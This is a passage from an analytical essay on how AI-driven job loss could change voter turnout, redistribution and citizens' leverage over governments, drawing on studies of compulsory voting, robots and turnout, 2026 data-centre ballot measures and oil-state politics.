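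Young people also vote less, especially in midterms. An estimated 27% of Americans aged 18 to 29 voted in 2022, according to The Fulcrum's *Young voters participated in midterm elections at near record rate* (2022), while turnout among all eligible people was about 46%. In 2026 the gap narrowed in at least two states, Colorado and Georgia. Turnout there rose most among people aged 18 to 25 and fell among those over 40 compared with 2022, according to an analysis by the political scientist Michael McDonald described in Henderson's *Young, diverse voters showed up to vote as older voters stayed home*. McDonald links the rise to grocery bills, student debt and slow wage growth, so economic hardship does not always keep people from voting.

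Abstention may explain much of that election's result. Using results from 13 states, the data scientist Lenny Bronner estimated that about 75% of the Democrats' gains came from differences in turnout, mostly because people who had previously voted for Trump stayed at home, and about 20% came from people who switched parties. In Michigan the turnout share was 133%, which means the Democrats would have gained even more from turnout alone, but other factors reduced their gains. These figures are model estimates because ballots are secret.

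Poorer non-voters would not all vote for the left. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans who had not voted in 2024 which candidate they preferred, 44% chose Donald Trump and 40% Kamala Harris. But Jan Leighley and Jonathan Nagler found in *Who Votes Now?* (2014) that American non-voters had long wanted more redistribution than voters did. A person can want higher benefits and still prefer the party that opposes them, for instance because of its position on immigration.

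### How abstention could change the tax rate

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out the best-known model of how voting affects redistribution in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In a simplified version, the government taxes all income at a single rate t and pays the proceeds back to everyone in equal amounts. The tax also wastes some money, because people work less or hide their income, and the waste grows faster than the rate. If the loss per person is t²/2 times the mean income, someone with income y ends up with:

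(1 − t) × y + (t − t²/2) × mean income

A small rise in the tax rate costs this person an amount proportional to y and brings back an amount proportional to (1 − t) × mean income. The person wants the rate to rise until the two are equal, which happens at:

t = 1 − y / mean income

If the result is negative, the person wants no tax. So anyone with an above-average income prefers a rate of zero, and the poorer someone is, the higher the rate they want.

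Take five citizens with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 130, so that the mean is 50.

| Income | Preferred tax rate | Final income if the rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 22 |
| 20 | 60% | 28 |
| 30 | 40% | 34 |
| 60 | 0% | 52 |
| 130 | 0% | 94 |

If all five vote, the middle voter decides. A proposal to raise the rate from 40% to 60% would lose by three votes to two, because the citizens with 30, 60 and 130 would oppose it. A proposal to cut the rate to 20% would also lose, because the three poorest would oppose it.

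If the two poorest citizens abstain, turnout is 60% and the middle voter has an income of 60. That voter wants no tax, so the rate falls to zero. The abstainers lose 12 and 8, the payments they would have received minus their taxes. If the poorest and the richest abstain instead, turnout is still 60%, but the middle voter has an income of 30 and the rate stays at 40%.

The model is also a reason to worry less about AI, as long as people vote. Suppose AI moves income from wages to the owners of capital, and the five incomes become 10, 15, 20, 60 and 145. The mean is still 50, but the middle voter now has 20 and wants a tax rate of 60%. The majority would vote to take back part of what it had lost. But if the two poorest abstain, the rate is zero, as it was before.

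The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone votes purely for their own income, the tax rate is the only issue, everyone understands how it affects them, and the winner keeps the promise. It also assumes that nobody donates to a campaign or threatens to move a company abroad. Real elections involve many issues, and record turnout in Saxony-Anhalt produced a victory for the far-right Alternative für Deutschland rather than for a party of redistribution. Comparisons between countries give only mixed support to the model's prediction that more unequal societies redistribute more. The model is most useful for its narrower prediction that policy should move towards what poorer people want when more of them vote.

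### Brazil's voting machines

The most convincing test comes from Brazil, where a change in voting technology gave many poor people an effective vote for the first time. People voting for state legislators once had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many Brazilians could barely read or write, and officials discarded a large share of the ballots as blank or invalid. The electronic machines that replaced paper ballots had a keypad like a telephone's and showed the candidate's photograph before the voter confirmed the choice.

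In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic voting machines. Thomas Fujiwara's *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) compared municipalities just above this cut-off with those just below it. The machines raised the share of ballots that counted by more than ten percentage points, and the effect was concentrated in places with less educated voters. Turnout hardly changed, since voting was already compulsory for most adults.

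State governments run much of Brazil's public health care, so Fujiwara compared whole states. In some, most voters lived in large municipalities and used the machines in 1998, while in others most had to wait until 2002. Spending shifted towards health care earlier in the first group, and the second group caught up after its voters got the machines. Fujiwara estimates that full adoption raised health spending by about a third. Mothers with little schooling then made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, but educated mothers, who relied less on public clinics, saw no such change.

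Brazil has only 27 states and federal districts, so the result for spending is less certain than the one for ballots. But a rival explanation seems unlikely, because it would have to account for the same shift happening at two different times in two groups of states, and for benefits that went only to less educated mothers.

Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found something similar in the United States in *Valuing the Vote* (2014). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the literacy tests that some southern states had used to stop Black citizens from voting. Counties with larger Black populations then received a greater share of state money than similar counties in southern states that had no such test. In 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the act, and turnout that November was up to ten percentage points higher than in 2022 in some of the mostly non-white counties that the act had specially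 protected. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports voting rights, suggests in Political Wire's *Surprising Turnout Rates in 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger about the ruling may have been the cause.

### What happened when governments made people vote

Compulsory voting is a more direct test of turnout, because it brings in people who could already vote but chose not to.

Australia's states introduced compulsory voting at different times over nearly three decades, beginning with Queensland in 1915. Before then, wealthy Australians were much more likely to vote than working-class ones. In *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, Anthony Fowler (2013) compared states that had just adopted the law with those that hadn't yet, and found that it raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 percentage points.

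That is a very large effect. If turnout rose from 67% to 91%, Labor's vote share rose from 45% to 53%, and existing voters did not change their minds, about three quarters of the new voters must have chosen Labor. This is possible in a country where politics was largely a contest between workers and employers, but the proportion is so high that Labor may also have been gaining for other reasons in the states that adopted the law.

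Fowler's evidence on policy is weaker. After Australia adopted compulsory voting for national elections in 1924, its pension spending grew more than one would expect from similar countries. But this compares one country with a few others, and many things besides turnout could have made Australian pensions more generous.

Between 1925 and 1948, the Swiss canton of Vaud fined people who didn't vote. *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* (Michael Bechtel, Dominik Hangartner and Lukas Schmid, 2016) compares Vaud's results in national referendums with those of other cantons, and finds that support for left-wing positions rose by up to 20 percentage points. This is at least as strong as the Australian result as evidence about votes, but much weaker as evidence about policy. Vaud had less than a tenth of the Swiss population, so even a 20-point shift there would have moved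 the national result by only about two points.

Austria is the clearest case of higher turnout with no detectable effect on policy. Its nine states introduced and abolished compulsory voting at different times, so Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi could compare them between 1949 and 2010 in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (2017). The laws raised turnout by about ten percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that they changed which parties won, how much the states spent or what they spent it on.

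### Why the results differ

The new voters in Brazil differed from those in Austria. Less educated Brazilians had already gone to the polling station and tried to vote, and they had a strong interest in public clinics. The Austrians who voted only because the law required it tended to have little interest in politics, little information and no attachment to a party. If such people divide their votes among the parties much as everyone else does, politicians have no reason to change policy.

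The number of new voters also matters. Suppose 80 of 100 citizens vote and split evenly between left and right, and a law brings in ten more, six of whom vote for the left. The left's share rises only from 50% to about 51%. A change that small might not alter any coalition, and would be hard to detect in nine states. Turnout in Austria was already very high without compulsion for most of this period, so there were few abstainers to bring in. Australia had many more abstainers, mostly from one class.

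New voters also need a way to turn their wishes into policy. Swiss referendums asked about particular policies, so voters did not need a party that shared their views. Brazil's states could decide to spend more on health. Austrian states, by contrast, raise little tax of their own, and the two largest parties shared power in most of them for much of the period. Even a real shift in votes might therefore have changed their budgets little.

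This explanation fits the four cases, but with so few, another could easily fit too. The safest prediction is that higher turnout will change policy most when there are many new voters and they want something different from existing voters. People who lose their jobs to AI could well want different policies, since they would have an obvious interest in benefits and in how the government taxes capital. It is less clear whether they would vote, but the effects of industrial robots on turnout offer some evidence.

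### Two remedies

Compulsory voting has the best evidence as a way to raise turnout. It raised turnout by about 10 points in Austria, where the authorities rarely enforced the fines, and by 24 in Australia. *Compulsory Voting, Habit Formation, and Political Participation* (2018), a second study by Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, found an increase of about 30 points in Vaud, but turnout quickly returned to its old level after the canton dropped the law. This is evidence against the idea that voting is a habit, or at least that people acquire the habit by voting to avoid a fine, so a country would have to keep the law to keep the benefits.

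There are reasonable objections to compulsory voting. Fines are harder on poor people, whom the law is meant to help, and many people think that a right to vote includes a right not to. The law can also bring in voters who choose almost at random, as the Austrian results suggest. It doesn't reliably favour one side, as Kast's victory in Chile shows, but that may make it easier to defend, because its purpose is to make politicians answer to everyone, not to help the left. It would also protect turnout if automation weakened the unions and workplaces that now encourage people to vote.

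Easier registration is a milder measure. *Voter Registration Costs and Disenfranchisement* (Céline Braconnier, Jean-Yves Dormagen and Vincent Pons, 2017) reports a randomised experiment run before France's 2012 elections. Canvassers visited some of 20,500 apartments, either to explain how to register or to offer to register people on the spot. Both kinds of visit increased registration, but the offer worked better. Of the people who registered because of a visit, 93% voted at least once that year, and they also became more interested in the elections, which suggests that lasting apathy had not kept them from registering.

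In the United States, Jacob Grumbach and Charlotte Hill (2022) found in *Rock the Registration* that letting people register on the day they vote raised turnout among those aged 18 to 24 by about 3 to 7 points. Young people move more often, so their registration is more often out of date. Registration rules can also lower turnout. Florida removed many people from its rolls before the 2026 election, most of them Democrats or people without a party, and McDonald thinks this may have lowered turnout among them.

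Making voting more convenient seems to matter less. South Korea lets people vote early at any polling station nationwide, and after two decades of decline its turnout recovered to 66% in 2020 and stayed there in 2024. But International IDEA does not expect early voting like this to raise turnout much in most other countries, since inconvenience explains only a small part of why people don't vote. Easier registration probably has similar limits. It helps people who already want to vote, whereas a fine for not voting can also move those who don't. There is also less evidence that easier registration changes what governments do.

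## How automation affects political participation

People who lose their jobs to AI might withdraw from politics, particularly if they think politicians can't help, or they might mobilise. Earlier automation mostly hit routine workers in the middle of the pay scale, whom IFOW, a British research institute, describes as a large group with a tradition of taking part in politics. Such people might well vote for whoever promises to protect their jobs.

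A simple equation shows where the predictions differ. A citizen votes if

B × P + D > c

B is how much better off the citizen would be if their preferred candidate won, P is the chance that one vote decides the election, D is the satisfaction of voting, whether from duty or party loyalty, and c is the cost in time and trouble. Losing a job could raise B, since benefits matter more to someone without a wage. It could also lower B, if no candidate seems able to do anything about machines. (Taken literally, the equation gives B almost no weight. If the right winner is worth $10,000 to a citizen and P is one in ten million, B × P is a tenth of a cent. But people may overestimate P, or simply feel more like voting when the result matters to them.)

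### Robots and turnout in the United States

*Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) is the most detailed test of the effect of industrial robots. It divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared how the number of votes changed between the presidential elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from the share of workers in each industry and the number of robots that industry added nationwide. For example, if carmakers nationwide added ten robots per thousand workers, and carmaking employed 5% of an area's workers, carmaking would add 0.5 robots per thousand workers to that area's exposure.

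Areas that adopted more robots may also have differed in other ways. Where unions were losing strength, for example, companies had less reason to replace workers with robots, and workers may have become less interested in politics. The researchers therefore used only the part of American adoption that they could predict from how fast the same industries adopted robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, and from where those industries had employed Americans in 1970. Weak unions in parts of America can't explain why European factories bought robots, so this part probably reflects improvements in the technology. The results could still be wrong if turnout in areas with many car factories was falling for some other reason, though the researchers adjusted for the size of the manufacturing sector and for earlier trends in voting.

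A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots, about half a robot per thousand workers, reduced the growth in votes for president by one percentage point over eight years. Average growth was 7.9%. The introduction describes this as a one-point fall in turnout, but the paper's direct estimate of the fall in turnout, as a share of adult citizens, is about half a point. In elections to the House of Representatives, the growth in votes fell by 1.3 points.

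The researchers calculated that each additional robot meant about 13 fewer voters. Earlier research had found that each one eliminated about six jobs. The drop in turnout would amount to a million fewer voters in each eight-year period, about 1% of the number who voted in 2000. This national total is less certain than the difference between areas, because the method can't detect any effect robots had on turnout everywhere at once.

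Chugunova and colleagues also used a national survey of more than 9,000 people. Those whose background made them one standard deviation more likely to do automatable work were about 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted. But that background included their father's job and education, which could affect voting for reasons unrelated to robots. In the same survey, living in an area with many robots made no difference once the researchers accounted for a person's own exposure to automation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots reduce the number of votes by more than they reduce the number of jobs.

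### Why imports had a different effect

Lower incomes alone can't explain why robots reduced voting. Competition from Chinese imports reduced incomes about as much as robots did, but it did not reduce turnout in presidential elections and may have slightly raised it in House elections. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered annual household income per adult by $762 for imports and $571 for robots, and the difference could be due to chance.

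To look for an explanation, the researchers ran an online experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021. Each person read a newspaper-style article about layoffs at a factory, and the reason given for the layoffs varied between articles.

| Reason for the layoffs | Layoffs were inevitable | Federal government could have prevented them | Government should do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labour-saving technology | 49.5% | 6% | 9% |
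| Foreign competition, especially from China | 30.3% | 21% | 5% |
| Restructuring by management | 36.8% | 3% | 11% |

People who think a layoff was inevitable have less to gain from electing anyone, so their B is lower. This explanation is plausible, but even fewer readers of the restructuring article thought the federal government could have prevented the layoffs. Trade may therefore be the unusual case, perhaps because tariffs are a familiar remedy. Nine in ten readers of the automation article still wanted the government to do something. Readers of all three articles also overwhelmingly agreed that voting is important, so the experiment doesn't show that fatalism keeps people from voting.

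Political parties may have made matters worse. In areas with more robots, presidential campaigns ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements. More of those advertisements linked jobs to trade, and fewer discussed social security or discussed jobs without mentioning trade. Workers who had lost jobs to robots would therefore have heard much more about China than about automation. Campaigns may have neglected these areas because they expected low turnout, and that neglect would give people even less reason to vote.

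### Unions and savings

The evidence suggests that workers affected by automation both vote and protest less. *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (Gonzalez-Rostani, 2024) used surveys from several rich democracies between 1995 and 2016 and found that workers in jobs more exposed to technological change were less likely to feel close to a party, vote or protest. These differences were smaller among wealthier people and where unions were strong.

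Savings can support people while they are out of work, and a union can tell its members which policies would help them and remind them to vote. The surveys can't prove that either protects participation, since places with strong unions differ from others in many ways. Unions may also be weakest when workers need them most. Balcázar (2022) finds in *Unions and robots* that robots reduced union membership and the unions' political influence in the United States between 2004 and 2014. Agnolin finds in a thesis on automation and politics that American areas more exposed to automation had fewer political candidates from the occupations it affected most. Workers who did vote therefore had fewer chances to vote for someone who had done their job.

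### What people expect from AI

AI could affect participation before it takes many jobs, because people react to what they expect. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for their politics and background.

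The same researchers ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read that AI would replace human work, and others read that it would create jobs. The first group reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with the future of AI. Because the experiments compared a gloomy scenario with a cheerful one, part of the gap may be due to the cheerful one raising people's trust.

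People reported these attitudes and intentions just after reading about AI, and the study did not measure voting. Someone who has lost trust in democracy may not vote, or may vote for a party that promises to overturn the system. The study also doesn't identify the psychological cause, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that telling people democratic choices can shape the future of AI might help. This would address the fatalism that Chugunova and colleagues found, but it is good advice only if citizens have that influence.

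Money may not be enough to restore people's trust. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was rigged. The link was strongest among those who valued their work mainly for its purpose, company or status. One in five workers said they would refuse to quit even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. But people who already distrust politics may also expect AI to do harm, so the survey can't show which belief came first.

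### What voters learn at work

Automation could also weaken democratic control among people who keep their jobs and go on voting. Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, sets out a mathematical model of how this might happen, using the example of a port. A customs specialist understands inspections and a terminal operator understands unloading, while a few coordinators understand how the parts fit together. All of them vote. The argument has four steps:

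1. People's jobs determine much of what they know.
2. Some policies, such as expanding the port, involve several fields at once. Coordinators can judge these better than specialists, who each know only one part.
3. Candidates put more effort into designing good policies when voters are better at telling good ones from bad.
4. Companies pay for knowledge that helps production, but nobody pays workers for being better-informed voters. The economy may therefore train too few people to understand the whole system.

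The effect of AI then depends on whose work it takes over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 voters are coordinators, who judge the port expansion correctly 80% of the time, and the other 80 are specialists, who are right 55% of the time. The average is 60%. If AI takes over specialist tasks and the number of coordinators rises to 40, the average rises to 65%. If AI takes over coordination and the number of coordinators falls to 10, the average falls to 57.5%. Bonomi shows that even a small saving can lead companies to automate coordination when automating specialist work would be better for society.

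When a policy benefits some groups at the expense of others, differences in how well voters understand it matter, as well as the average. Voters who understand such policies respond more strongly to them, so candidates direct more spending towards those voters. An elite that coordinates could then get more than its share of spending, even though everyone has one vote.

The evidence for the model is limited. Dutch workers answer questions about family policy more accurately when the questions match what they know from work, and Europeans with supervisory or strategic duties know more about inflation and the European Central Bank. Bonomi notes that these associations do not establish cause. People who follow the news may be more likely to become managers. The voters in the model are also its workers, so it barely applies to people whom AI leaves without a job. METR's finding that AI systems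 do better at well-specified tasks than at those requiring judgement is mildly encouraging, if coordination requires more judgement than specialist work.

### The votes against data centres

The best evidence that AI can mobilise people comes from the American elections of November 2026. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. The campaign group Data Center Resistance says the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group is not neutral, but if its figure is even roughly right, this is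 another case where heavy spending failed to win votes.

The measures were often milder than the headlines suggested. Several apply only to large sites, such as those using more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Local governments had passed more than 300 bans before the election, but these had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Companies expected to open 38 gigawatts of capacity by 2027. The new limits may affect later projects more.

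It is also doubtful that fear of automation drove these votes. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their community, including 52% of Republicans. Asked for their reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% their utility bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safety, argues in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. The survey gives this little support, though people may find it easier to complain about noise than to explain a more general unease. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) does report that most voters thought AI did more harm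 than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby.

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But voters tend to call many things major factors. About nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

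None of these polls shows that AI led anyone to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. Turnout was high nationally, for many reasons. A better test would compare turnout in towns that had a data-centre measure on the ballot with turnout in similar towns that didn't.

But politicians did respond, some of them before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium and said Abbott's policy was a pause "in name only".

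### From factory robots to office work

The studies of robots measured real votes over 16 years, so they are better evidence about turnout than the polls on AI. But they found an effect of only half a percentage point, while turnout in Minnesota and West Virginia differed by more than 30 points in 2026. By the researchers' figures, lowering turnout by ten points would take ten more robots per thousand workers, an increase of about 20 standard deviations in their data. Studies of robots cannot show what would happen if AI replaced workers on that scale.

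AI may also replace different people than earlier automation did, such as office workers rather than factory workers. Office workers are usually better educated and vote more, so their turnout could fall further. But they also tend to have more savings, which were associated with a smaller loss of participation in Gonzalez-Rostani's surveys. In Britain between 1997 and 2013, digital technology was associated with higher turnout among highly skilled workers and lower turnout among those with little education. This pattern could continue if AI helps skilled workers, but it could end if AI replaces them.

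AI may meet more political resistance than robots did. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI threatens more kinds of worker, including well-paid ones, so parties have more to gain from opposing it. During earlier automation, populist parties blamed trade and migration rather than technology. In November 2023 the researchers surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The largest group (37.5%) expected AI to replace workers' skills and harm consumers while companies profited. Compared with people who expected AI to complement workers' skills, this group was more supportive of taxing and regulating AI, but also of reducing immigration. They were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States, and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada. Anger about AI could therefore help very different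 parties, and some of it may still be directed at immigrants.

Voters also seem less fatalistic about data centres than people were about factory automation in 2021. But residents can vote against a data centre because it needs a site and often a town's permission, whereas an accounting firm can replace half its staff with software without anyone's permission. The ballot measures on data centres are therefore weak evidence that people who lose office jobs will think voting can help them.

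Automation's effect on political participation depends much on whether parties offer anything to the workers at risk from it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% were about AI and work. Of the policy responses politicians mentioned, 55.2% concerned promoting AI and investing in it, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income. Radical-right parties, which workers at risk from automation have been more likely to support, mostly sided with the mainstream right in promoting AI.

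Politicians may think existing benefits are enough as long as few people have lost jobs to AI. They can also change course quickly. For example, American Democrats united against data centres only about a year before the 2026 election, after local opposition had made the issue likely to win votes.

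## What citizens lose when the state needs their work and taxes less

Even people who never vote or protest have some influence over a government that needs their work and taxes. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could take this influence away, and they apply the argument to companies too. Today a government recovers some of what it spends on schools by taxing wages, and a company that is short of programmers offers them high salaries and free meals. If AI systems do the work instead, neither earns a return on what it spends on people, so Drago and Laine expect both to spend less.

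Drago and Laine argue that a government that expects no taxes from pupils has no financial reason to pay for schools, even though parents may well want human teachers. They are responding to the objection that people will always want other people to do some jobs, such as teaching.

A stronger objection is that governments already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it. Pensions and care for the very old are among the largest items in rich countries' budgets, and the recipients have mostly stopped working. Governments pay because old people vote, and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. So in a democracy, losing tax revenue from work would produce the curse only if people's votes also lost much of their influence. Drago and Laine accept in a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* that institutions are slow to change, but they expect incentives to outweigh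 this in the long run.

### Oil money and democracy

Drago and Laine named their idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and slower growth than one would expect. Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil rather than by taxing their people's work. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term roughly this meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states where the money comes from abroad, goes straight to the government, and is produced by only a few people. According to the theory, such a government can keep taxes low and buy support, so the public has less reason to demand a say.

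In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and examined whether its fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He adjusted for income, religion, the country's earlier score and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money it earns goes to them or to private companies.

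Taxation seems to explain only a small part of oil's effect. When Ross accounted for the share of revenue that each government raised from taxes on income, profits and sales, the estimated effect shrank by 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, which may explain a little more. Ross's measure of taxation includes taxes on company profits, so a state that raised all its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits would count as one that taxes its society. His results can't show whether it matters that the taxes come from people's work.

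The larger problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia might be an absolute monarchy even if nobody had found oil there. Ross notes in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this objection central. Using data going back to 1800, they compared countries with their own past and found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic.

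Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), where they reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries contain very little information about oil, since no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and the difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past.

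They attribute the change to governments in the developing world taking over their oil industries in the 1970s. Foreign companies had previously kept most of the profits. This explanation fits the timing, but after 1980 communism also collapsed in Eastern Europe and military governments fell across Latin America, and many of those countries exported little oil. If they became democratic for reasons unrelated to oil, the comparison exaggerates oil's effect.

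Oil has probably made it harder for autocracies to become democracies since about 1980. If Andersen and Ross are right about the cause, oil harmed democracy only once governments themselves received the money. That would complicate proposals to protect democracy by taxing AI, because such a tax would also give governments a large income that doesn't depend on their citizens.

### Norway and Oman

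About 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from oil, and Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It has been a stable democracy, with honest officials and a free press, since 1905, decades before it found oil. The government invests the oil money in a fund, and a budget rule limits how much of that money it may spend each year. The fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote.

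Broader comparisons point the same way as Norway's example. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls from natural resources had no effect on the political systems of democracies but made some autocracies more autocratic. Ross's estimates also imply that oil does less harm to democracy in richer countries. A discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person were $800, but by 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Most countries with large AI industries are richer than that, and many are democracies, so the oil evidence gives them some reason for optimism.

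However, Norway has always needed its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes. Its example shows that good institutions can survive a large extra income, but not that they could survive if most citizens' work became worthless.

Drago and Laine use research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog to show what can happen without democracy. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Oman built public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s.

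A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still treat them well. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman plainly don't live in abject poverty, although *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) claims that they do, as do most Venezuelans. Omanis have good hospitals, but they have very little democratic control and can't vote their ruler out. Their situation is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

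AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the curse stronger. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has some reason to educate people for what comes afterwards, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI gives rulers no such reason because it doesn't run out. A ruler with oil money still needs soldiers and officials, whereas AI might eventually replace them. On the other hand, AI companies sell much of their output to customers at home, while an oil state can sell to foreigners and ignore its own people's purchasing power. But Drago and Laine think companies and rich individuals could eventually trade mainly with one another. No existing economy works like that, so oil states provide no evidence about whether this could happen.

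### Whether paying tax makes people demand more

The theory also predicts that individuals demand more from a government that taxes them. Researchers can test this by experiment.

The best test comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government had almost never collected property tax from ordinary residents. In 2016 it sent collectors door to door in some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. They registered each owner, painted a tax number on the house and asked for the money. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) found that the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents also became about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household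 income in transport and lost time, so it required more commitment than answering a survey.

Participation was linked to being on the register without having paid, and those who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't. Many people at the meetings demanded better services in exchange for future payments. One asked why residents should pay when the government did nothing about erosion. Weigel concludes that people were mostly bargaining, although the campaign may also have convinced some that the government could do something useful.

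If that is right, people gain influence when they have something the government wants and can withhold it. Someone who has lost a job to AI has no income tax to withhold. But the experiment measured what happens when a very weak state starts to tax people. Citizens who have paid taxes all their lives might keep their expectations long after the government stops needing their money.

The evidence from Indonesia is more mixed. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013), canvassers visited 1,863 people in Blora, a district that gets most of its revenue from the central government. One group got 14,000 rupiah for taking part and had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax, while the other got 10,000 and paid nothing, so both kept about a dollar. The canvassers then told the first group how much of the district's budget came from taxes, and the second how much came from windfalls such as oil revenue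 and central grants.

In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% in the windfall group. Both groups were equally likely to walk to a mailbox and return a postcard about the government's performance. Among people who had heard nothing about actual spending, the tax group used the postcards more often to demand improvement. But after the canvassers showed people how little of the budget reached them, the windfall group objected to the waste just as much. Better information about public spending might therefore make up for some of what is lost when people stop paying tax. (According to FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, researchers who reran Paler's analysis with the original data reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.)

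*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, reports that people in experiments in Ghana and Uganda demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. In an earlier version of the research, *Taxation without Representation?*, roughly half of the participants were willing to sign petitions and donate money to have the spending monitored, whatever its source. The researchers suggest that people there feel they own all public money and hardly notice taxes included in the price of goods.

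*Owning It*, which also reports experiments in Uganda and Ghana, supports the first explanation. People who felt more strongly that public money was theirs demanded more from those who spent it. Taxation may therefore be only one way to create that feeling. A country that taught its citizens to see AI revenue as their own might keep them just as demanding, although the government might not have to listen to them.

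### What a strike would cost

Economists often describe an economy's output with a formula that also gives a rough measure of workers' leverage:

Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the amount of work people do, and 1 − a is the labour share if workers earn what their work adds to output. If 30% of workers go on strike and capital stays the same, L falls to 0.7 of its usual level, so output falls to 0.7^(1−a) of its usual level.

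| Labour share | Fall in output if 30% of workers stop | Workers who must stop to cut output by 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 51% |
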